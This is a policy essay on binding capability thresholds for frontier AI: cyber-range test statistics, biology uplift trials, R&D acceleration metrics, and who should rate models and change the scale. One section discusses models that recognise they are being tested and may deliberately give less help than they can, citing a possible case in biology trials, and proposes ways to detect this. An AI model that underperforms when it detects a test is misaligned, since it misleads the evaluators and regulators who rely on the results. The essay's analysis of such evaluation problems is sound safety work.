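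Anterola and colleagues say their trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They chose it because no model before 2026 could carry out the whole attack. That is a reasonable threshold, but it relies on a judgement about which abilities matter.

### One completed attack

Under the proposed floor, a developer would need extra safeguards once its model completed all 32 steps of an exercise called The Last Ones within a budget of 100 million tokens. The exercise, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, simulates a company network of about 20 machines with nobody defending it. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately left a way through. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the exercise.

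The table combines the paper's figures with AISI's own. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test of a newer version. The result for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, comes from a joint British and American test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Released | Average steps | Full completions |
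|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 (OpenAI's report) or 3 of 10 (AISI's) |
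| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

One success in ten runs satisfies the paper's statistical safeguard, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is then about 0.25%, just above zero.

The number of runs therefore matters as much as the threshold. For a model that completes the attack 5% of the time, going from ten runs to thirty raises the chance of triggering the floor from 40% to 79%. The paper says testers must fix the number in advance but doesn't specify it.

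A single completion is still evidence of capability, because a model can't guess its way through 32 steps. The British and American testers concluded from Kimi K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help. But the floor might not apply consistently. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an identical model would have a 35% chance of failing all ten runs and avoiding the floor.

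A regulator could ask for stronger proof, for example by requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 5%. That takes three successes in ten runs, or five in thirty. The table shows how often each rule would trigger.

| Rule | True success rate 5% | True success rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 runs | 40% | 89% |
| At least 1 success in 30 runs | 79% | 99.9% |
| At least 3 successes in 10 runs | 1% | 32% |
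| At least 5 successes in 30 runs | 2% | 74% |

Under the stricter standard of proof, almost no model triggers the threshold by luck, but ten runs miss two-thirds of the models whose true success rate is one in five. GPT-5.5's rating would also have depended on whether the regulator used the report of two successes or the report of three.

For a safety floor, one success in thirty runs is the better rule because an attacker can also try more than once, although it catches many models with a low success rate. The extra runs are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, so thirty would cost about $2,550.

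### How test choices change the score

The token budget can determine whether a model passes. In its tests of shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. It uses the results to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The cap lets AISI compare models, but it understates what they can do. AISI says that without the cap, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

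The same token budget also costs different amounts on different models. The $85 run on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with open weights. If a model at the lower price completed the attack in only 2% of runs, an attacker with $85 could run it 71 times and have a 76% chance of at least one success. A floor could account for this by setting a second budget in dollars and triggering if a model succeeded within either budget.

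Scores can differ even more when a developer chooses its own tasks and test harness. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues report a top score of about 20% on the full set, but 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its internal harness. Both the models and the tests differ, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap is due to better hacking. Anterola and colleagues accept the full set as a possible common measure but reject OpenAI's version.

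Which model looks more capable can also depend on the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Mythos Preview completed the 32-step exercise more often than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on AISI's separate hacking tasks. The gap on the hacking tasks was within the margin of error, and the difference on the exercise could also be chance, since each model had only ten runs.

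A rating also has to specify the exact version of the model. Mythos Preview completed an exercise in three of ten runs in AISI's first test, and a newer version completed it in six of ten in the second. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second exercise that no model had solved before, so the improvement was probably real. A law that let a developer keep its rating until it released a model with a new name would miss such improvements.

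### When a model recognises the test

A model may do worse on a test because it has detected signs that it is being tested. For instance, a simulated network has no real employees, and its machines may lack the clutter of real office computers. Anterola and colleagues note that developers' recent safety reports describe models getting better at recognising tests.

They suspect this might have affected Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan biological attacks. Measured help rose from 1.82 times the baseline with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. It may have detected the trial and given less help than it could, or the difference may have been noise, which is hard to rule out because the trials were small and the published figures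 have no confidence intervals.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, this weakens the evidence from a failed test much more than from a passed one, because a model that completes the attack can do it whether or not it recognised the test. A floor that triggers on success will therefore rarely restrict a model wrongly because of recognition, but it may miss a dangerous one. Testers could check for this by running the same attack in a plain simulation and in one filled with realistic emails and user activity. If the model does better in the realistic one, the plain version probably understates its ability.

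### One test for an American and a Chinese model

The test of Kimi K3 shows that governments can compare rival companies' models quickly. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it with the same attack exercise and token budget they had used for American models, and published their first results on 23 July. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

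Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model had met the proposed trigger before the planned date, but the result created no obligation because there was no binding floor. If the floor had been law, a regulator with the same evidence would have had four days to act.

The test conditions differed between models. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. But they published these differences, so a regulator could allow for them. Developers that rate their own models don't have to accept that much scrutiny.

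### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but can't fill in any of its terms. Researchers can use records of attacks and losses for cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record of how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate these figures, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

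There is also no equivalent of the 32-step exercise. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and finds no independently validated test that covers all six and that models haven't already mastered. The best-developed tests measure knowledge. On one virology test, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but answering questions is different from doing the laboratory work.

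The paper can therefore only outline a floor. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor might trigger if the overall chance at least doubled in a sufficiently pessimistic scenario. Only gains at the stages that depend on materials or practical skill would count because, according to the paper, models already score near the maximum at the planning stage and improvement there would leave the overall chance unchanged.

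That reason conflicts with the paper's formula. The overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling the chance of success at planning doubles the total, however difficult the later stages are. The restriction makes sense only if planning is already so easy that a model can't raise the chance of success much. A regulator would need evidence of that before excluding gains at that stage.

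Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), which describes the developers' shared approach to biological thresholds, similarly concludes that a single test is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it is unclear which combination of tests would. It also says that "significant" help, the condition in most developers' thresholds, has no agreed meaning.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

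The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to some and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that mimic building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

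Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group reached the step.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the law set the threshold at a doubling, the largest trial of its kind would not be enough to tell whether these models had crossed it. Developers and critics could then draw opposite conclusions from the same trial, citing either the low completion rate as proof of safety or the intermediate steps as proof of danger.

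The main problem was that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Each person would need eight weeks of laboratory time, and newer models could appear before the trial finished. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before this one ended.

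The results are also specific to these users. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those given AI became less convinced over time that it was helping. Novices who were better at using AI might have got more from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, especially for newer models or for tools that automate laboratory work.

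For now, a law could require every developer to run agreed biological tests and publish the results with margins of error, but it couldn't credibly set a score that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Caputo and colleagues recommend defining levels by concrete scenarios when numerical estimates are too uncertain. Developers would then share a description of the danger, though raters could still disagree about how close a particular model was to it.

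### Five times the normal pace

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues don't try to estimate harm. They measure how quickly a company's models improve, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. The rate of progress is

rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between them

The company crosses the threshold if, over at least three months, this rate is at least five times its past rate. The past rate must come from a fixed period, because a moving baseline would rise with each acceleration and progress might never look unusually fast.

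The paper applies this to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 a little over four months later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier rate of 16.4. To cross the threshold, Anthropic would have had to gain 30 points in that time instead of 16, so small errors in the scores would not have changed the result.

Anterola and colleagues chose five times the normal pace of progress because it comes from OpenAI's threshold for the fastest progress, and they wanted a floor that every company had already accepted in some form. They show that it can match Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the pace. Doubling the pace for a year produces one extra year of progress. Going five times as fast for three months produces the same amount, because it adds four times the normal pace for a quarter of a year.

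The match holds only for those durations. A company that progressed at four times its normal pace for three years would gain nine extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. The floor may also come too late, because it measures how fast a company improved before the new model could help with research. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold, but the paper's example had put the company at little more than half the proposed floor in April.

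A better rule would measure how far a company had moved ahead of its previous trend. Mythos Preview put Anthropic about 10 points ahead of its trend, when a normal year's progress was 16.4 points. The regulator could set the trigger at one extra year of progress within any twelve months, which would catch both a short burst and a longer acceleration.

It would still be hard to establish why progress sped up, because a company may simply have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that rapid progress could justify more caution whatever its cause. Anthropic also calculated its index scores from a different selection of tests than Epoch uses, so the public can't compare them directly with other companies' scores. "Five times as fast" also assumes that a ten-point gain means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. These measurements are good enough to justify requiring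 a company to report and explain a sudden acceleration, but they are a weak basis for automatically stopping its work.

### How long a cyber threshold would last

The strongest models already do too well on the 32-step exercise for it to distinguish between them. On 20 July 2026, Anterola and colleagues wrote that models had not yet mastered it, and gave a best average of 22 steps. The joint report on Kimi K3, first published three days later, gave the 28.5-step average for the best American models and listed seven completions in ten runs for one of them.

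AISI had begun to build harder exercises, including one called Zero Energy, which took five months. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier exercise, and its designers left no deliberate way through. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

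When results are this lopsided, it hardly matters whether a test uses ten runs or thirty. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 74%. Random variation is a problem mainly for models near the threshold, such as Kimi K3, and capability has sometimes risen so fast that a new generation of models passed the threshold without landing near it.

But Zero Energy also had a fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. If the law had made Zero Energy the threshold for a Critical rating, OpenAI could have argued that its models never passed the test as written. AISI plans to correct the fault, but results from the new version won't be directly comparable with the old ones. A binding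 rule would have to specify whether a rating stands while testers repair the test. Keeping the higher rating until a retest would be safer, and the retest need not take long to arrange, since a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

Even a perfect result would not show that a model could break into any well-protected company, because Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to the attack and left out the cloud services that most organisations use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against drawing that conclusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A legal threshold based on the exercise should therefore refer only to a model's ability to break into unattended networks of this kind.

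The lowest threshold doesn't need to rise just because every new model crosses it. A model that can take over a weakly defended network is no less dangerous because other models can do the same, although restricting it may prevent less harm once people can download a similar one. But without new exercises, the regulator becomes less able to tell a High model from a Critical one, and AISI's experience suggests that an exercise can take longer to build than it remains useful.

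A yearly review would probably be too slow. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year, and the models released that April exceeded the trend. AISI also found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator should therefore review the harder cyber tests at least every six months and have the next exercise ready before models solve the current one.

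## Who should assign the rating, and who should be able to change the scale?

An outside tester that the developer neither chooses nor pays should assign the rating, and a public body should make the final decision on any change to the scale. An experiment with Indian factories supports using independent testers, because auditors reported far more honestly once someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. Giving a public body the final decision is harder to defend, since governments can also distort a scale and the US government has little testing capacity of its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to write common standards themselves, through an industry body with no government supervisor.

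### Four possible raters

| Rater | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including training records and unreleased versions | Highest for its own model | Lowest, because it profits from an early release | Can test throughout training |
| An auditor it pays | Whatever the developer agrees to | Varies, and few people can do the work | Weak if the developer can replace the auditor | Depends on when the developer grants access |
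| A rival developer | Probably only models already on sale | High | No loyalty to the developer, but a stake in the result | Fast, but after release |
| A government institute | Mostly voluntary | High in places, with few staff | No commercial interest, but open to political pressure | A week for the first results on Kimi K3 |

The biggest problem for outside raters is getting access to models. Companies grant it at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Anthropic, for example, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls a first for a major model.

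Elon Musk has proposed that rival developers test one another's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a narrower agreement, under which each could probe the other's commercial models over the internet but could not keep the other's data. Those tests could find jailbreaks, but they would come too late to inform the decision to put a model on sale, and they would miss models that a company uses only internally. A rival could also be too harsh, because it gains if a competitor has to delay a launch, or too lenient, because that competitor will soon be testing its own model. A rival's findings would be useful evidence for another rater, but the rival should not assign the rating itself.

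A government institute has no product to sell, but it can be short of money and exposed to politics. CAISI, the American testing centre, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become involved and that staff were now expected to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more prominence and money.

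To solve the access problem, Amodei proposed in September that third-party evaluators be embedded in the company, with permanent access to verify safety measures. They could then see early versions of a model and notice if the developer submitted a weaker one for rating. In a second essay, on 30 November, he added mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That commentary, which is hostile to Amodei, argues that the groups likely to supply evaluators are too close to Anthropic through funding and personal ties. Whether or not this criticism is fair, Anthropic could address it by letting someone else choose the evaluators.

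Permanent access also creates a security risk. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Embedded evaluators could reduce that risk by working on the developer's machines and taking away only their results.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, much as an AI developer might. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

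Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run jointly with the state regulator. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (roughly $900).
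- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges made surprise checks at some of those plants too and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often only just. Such false readings were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new system.

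Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where few organisations can test the strongest models and a regulator can't easily replace testers it distrusts.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the other group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard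 deviations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell.

We can't tell from the experiment which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a few of the readings.

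### Which of these features do AI audits have?

AI proposals have concentrated on certifying auditors. California has passed one law creating a registry of AI auditors and another setting up a framework for independent verification organisations (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The voluntary White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, adds outside audits to two layers of internal checks (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Certification can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop competent ones from trying to please their clients. Gujarat was already certifying auditors when 29% of readings were false.

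Some proposals also deal with payment. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators, but the fee couldn't depend on the result. That removes the most direct pressure, but a lenient auditor still has an advantage if the developer can hire someone else next year, as it can for the yearly audits in Illinois. Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body comes closer to Gujarat's central pool, but it doesn't include random assignment or surprise checks on auditors.

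A government institute could cheaply repeat the auditors' tests for cyberattack risks, so it could recheck every model instead of one in five. It would have to judge auditors on many results, because two honestly run tests of the same model can differ by chance. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to justify for biological risks, where no repeatable test can settle a disagreement.

Random assignment would also work less well than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms audited plants. If only four organisations can test a frontier model and one has financial ties to its developer, the regulator has three to choose from. Even so, the developer could no longer pick the most lenient tester.

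### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most capable models before release. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair.

His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, but its authority comes from the SEC, the securities regulator, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

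In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the new body set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train for them.

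The Trump administration considered a similar regulator that would report to the SEC, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop the plan. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027.

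*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, describes four functions under discussion for the Authority: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The Authority would also set the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment.

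None of this necessarily gives "High" a common meaning. The Authority could use certified auditors to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their own promises and still let each company set its own capability thresholds. That would resemble California's SB 53, but without enforcement by the attorney general.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre. The group had not settled its membership either, but it didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Their models could fall under the standards later if they became capable enough. Stan adds that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the companies had not yet approached everyone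 on their list.

An unreliable website reported that the Authority launched in October, but no established news organisation appears to have confirmed this. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still described a FINRA-style body as one of several ideas being discussed.

### A cartel, or a regulator without a government?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI graded, but neither fact shows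 that his objection is wrong.

Hassabis's proposal would put open-source representatives on the board, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board with an independent majority. The proposal would also let any organisation qualify as a frontier developer and exempt models below the frontier. A small developer would therefore have no tests to pay for at first, but it might also have no say in the rules until its models were good enough for the rules to apply.

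The burden on developers of open models is harder to remove. The cyber tests cost little, but a month's wait and the staff to handle an audit matter more to a small company than to Google. Exempting open models altogether would be a mistake, since a developer can't recall published weights. It would be fairer to base exemptions on capability and pay for small developers' tests from the common fund.

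Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that doing both could look like "moat digging", or leading companies protecting themselves from competitors.

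The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a test and publishing the results makes it easier for customers to compare products. An agreement to release models more slowly leaves customers with less, which is what antitrust law exists to prevent. Hassabis's plan includes both, because the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. An antitrust waiver could cover tests and incident reports, and leave any slowdown for a government to order.

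The planned Authority also lacks the legal backing that FINRA gets from the SEC. Brokers can't ignore FINRA, but a developer could refuse to join the Authority, or leave when a rating became inconvenient. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from financial regulation that bodies of this kind can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. In June, Amodei also preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

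Supporters of the industry plan can reply that waiting for the government would mean having no common standards in the meantime. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves before it became more involved. Tam notes in *United States* that bills in Congress that would require audits had not passed by late November. The government also lacks the capacity to detect the risks or judge developers' safeguards, according to law professor Kevin Frazier's abstract in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

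These are good reasons to let the companies start work on shared tests and incident reports, but weaker reasons to let them set the threshold for High, because that threshold determines when their own products need extra safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a similar division, in which companies could pay for shared testing equipment but only money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Even FINRA's public majority may not be enough protection, since critics worry that public members' own conflicts of interest can gradually shift the board's priorities.

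### Who may move a threshold

Whoever controls the scale will have to change it often, and a technical correction can also be a large concession to developers. Suppose developers ask for a High rating to require at least five completed attacks in thirty runs, up from one, so that a single lucky run can't decide the result. A model with a 20% success rate would then avoid the rating about a quarter of the time, instead of almost never.

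Commercial pressure can also make a scale too strict. An established developer may welcome an expensive new test that it can afford and a newcomer can't. A rule that only made it difficult to loosen the scale would not prevent this.

| Method | Who changes the scale | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed in statute | The legislature | Months at best, often years | New dangers stay outside the law |
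| Delegated technical standard | An expert body, within limits set by statute | Weeks or months | Companies and politicians can put pressure on the body |
| Scheduled review | An expert body or panel, on fixed dates | Every few months or every year | A new danger may not wait for the next date |

A regulator could use all three. A statute suits the parts that rarely need to change, such as how much harm counts as catastrophic, who must submit models and who can block a release. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries doesn't need updating as models get better at hacking, but tests and capability thresholds do, so they belong in a technical standard.

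Governments differ on whether to issue such a standard themselves. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. On 18 November, California's expert group recommended that the state, not companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

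Scheduled reviews would keep the technical standard up to date. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first and replacing those that models have mastered. The old threshold should stay in force until the reviewers agree on a new one. If it expired automatically, a developer could escape it by dragging out the review.

Dangers that appear between reviews need a faster procedure. The body's technical staff could add a danger or tighten a threshold immediately, but only for six months unless a public board confirmed the change. The time limit would protect small developers from a false alarm that benefited their larger rivals. Before loosening a threshold, the body would have to publish its evidence, invite objections and get the board's approval. The looser threshold shouldn't apply to a model already under test, because a developer could then lobby to avoid a rating it expected.

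The board would need protection from the government as well as from developers. Fixed terms would make it harder for a president to remove members who refused to loosen a threshold, and a duty to publish test results would let outsiders check whether the evidence supported the decision.

Before changing the scale permanently, the body could rate the same 20 past models on both the old and new scales and publish both sets of ratings. If the number rated High fell from six to two, the change would clearly be more than a minor correction. America's heart transplant committee did something similar when it estimated how many earlier patients would not have met its stricter definition.

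The regulator should sometimes change the safeguards that a rating requires without changing the threshold for that rating. For example, if people could already download a model as capable as Heron, the regulator could relax the safeguards required for a High rating but keep Heron rated High, so that the public record still showed what the model can do.
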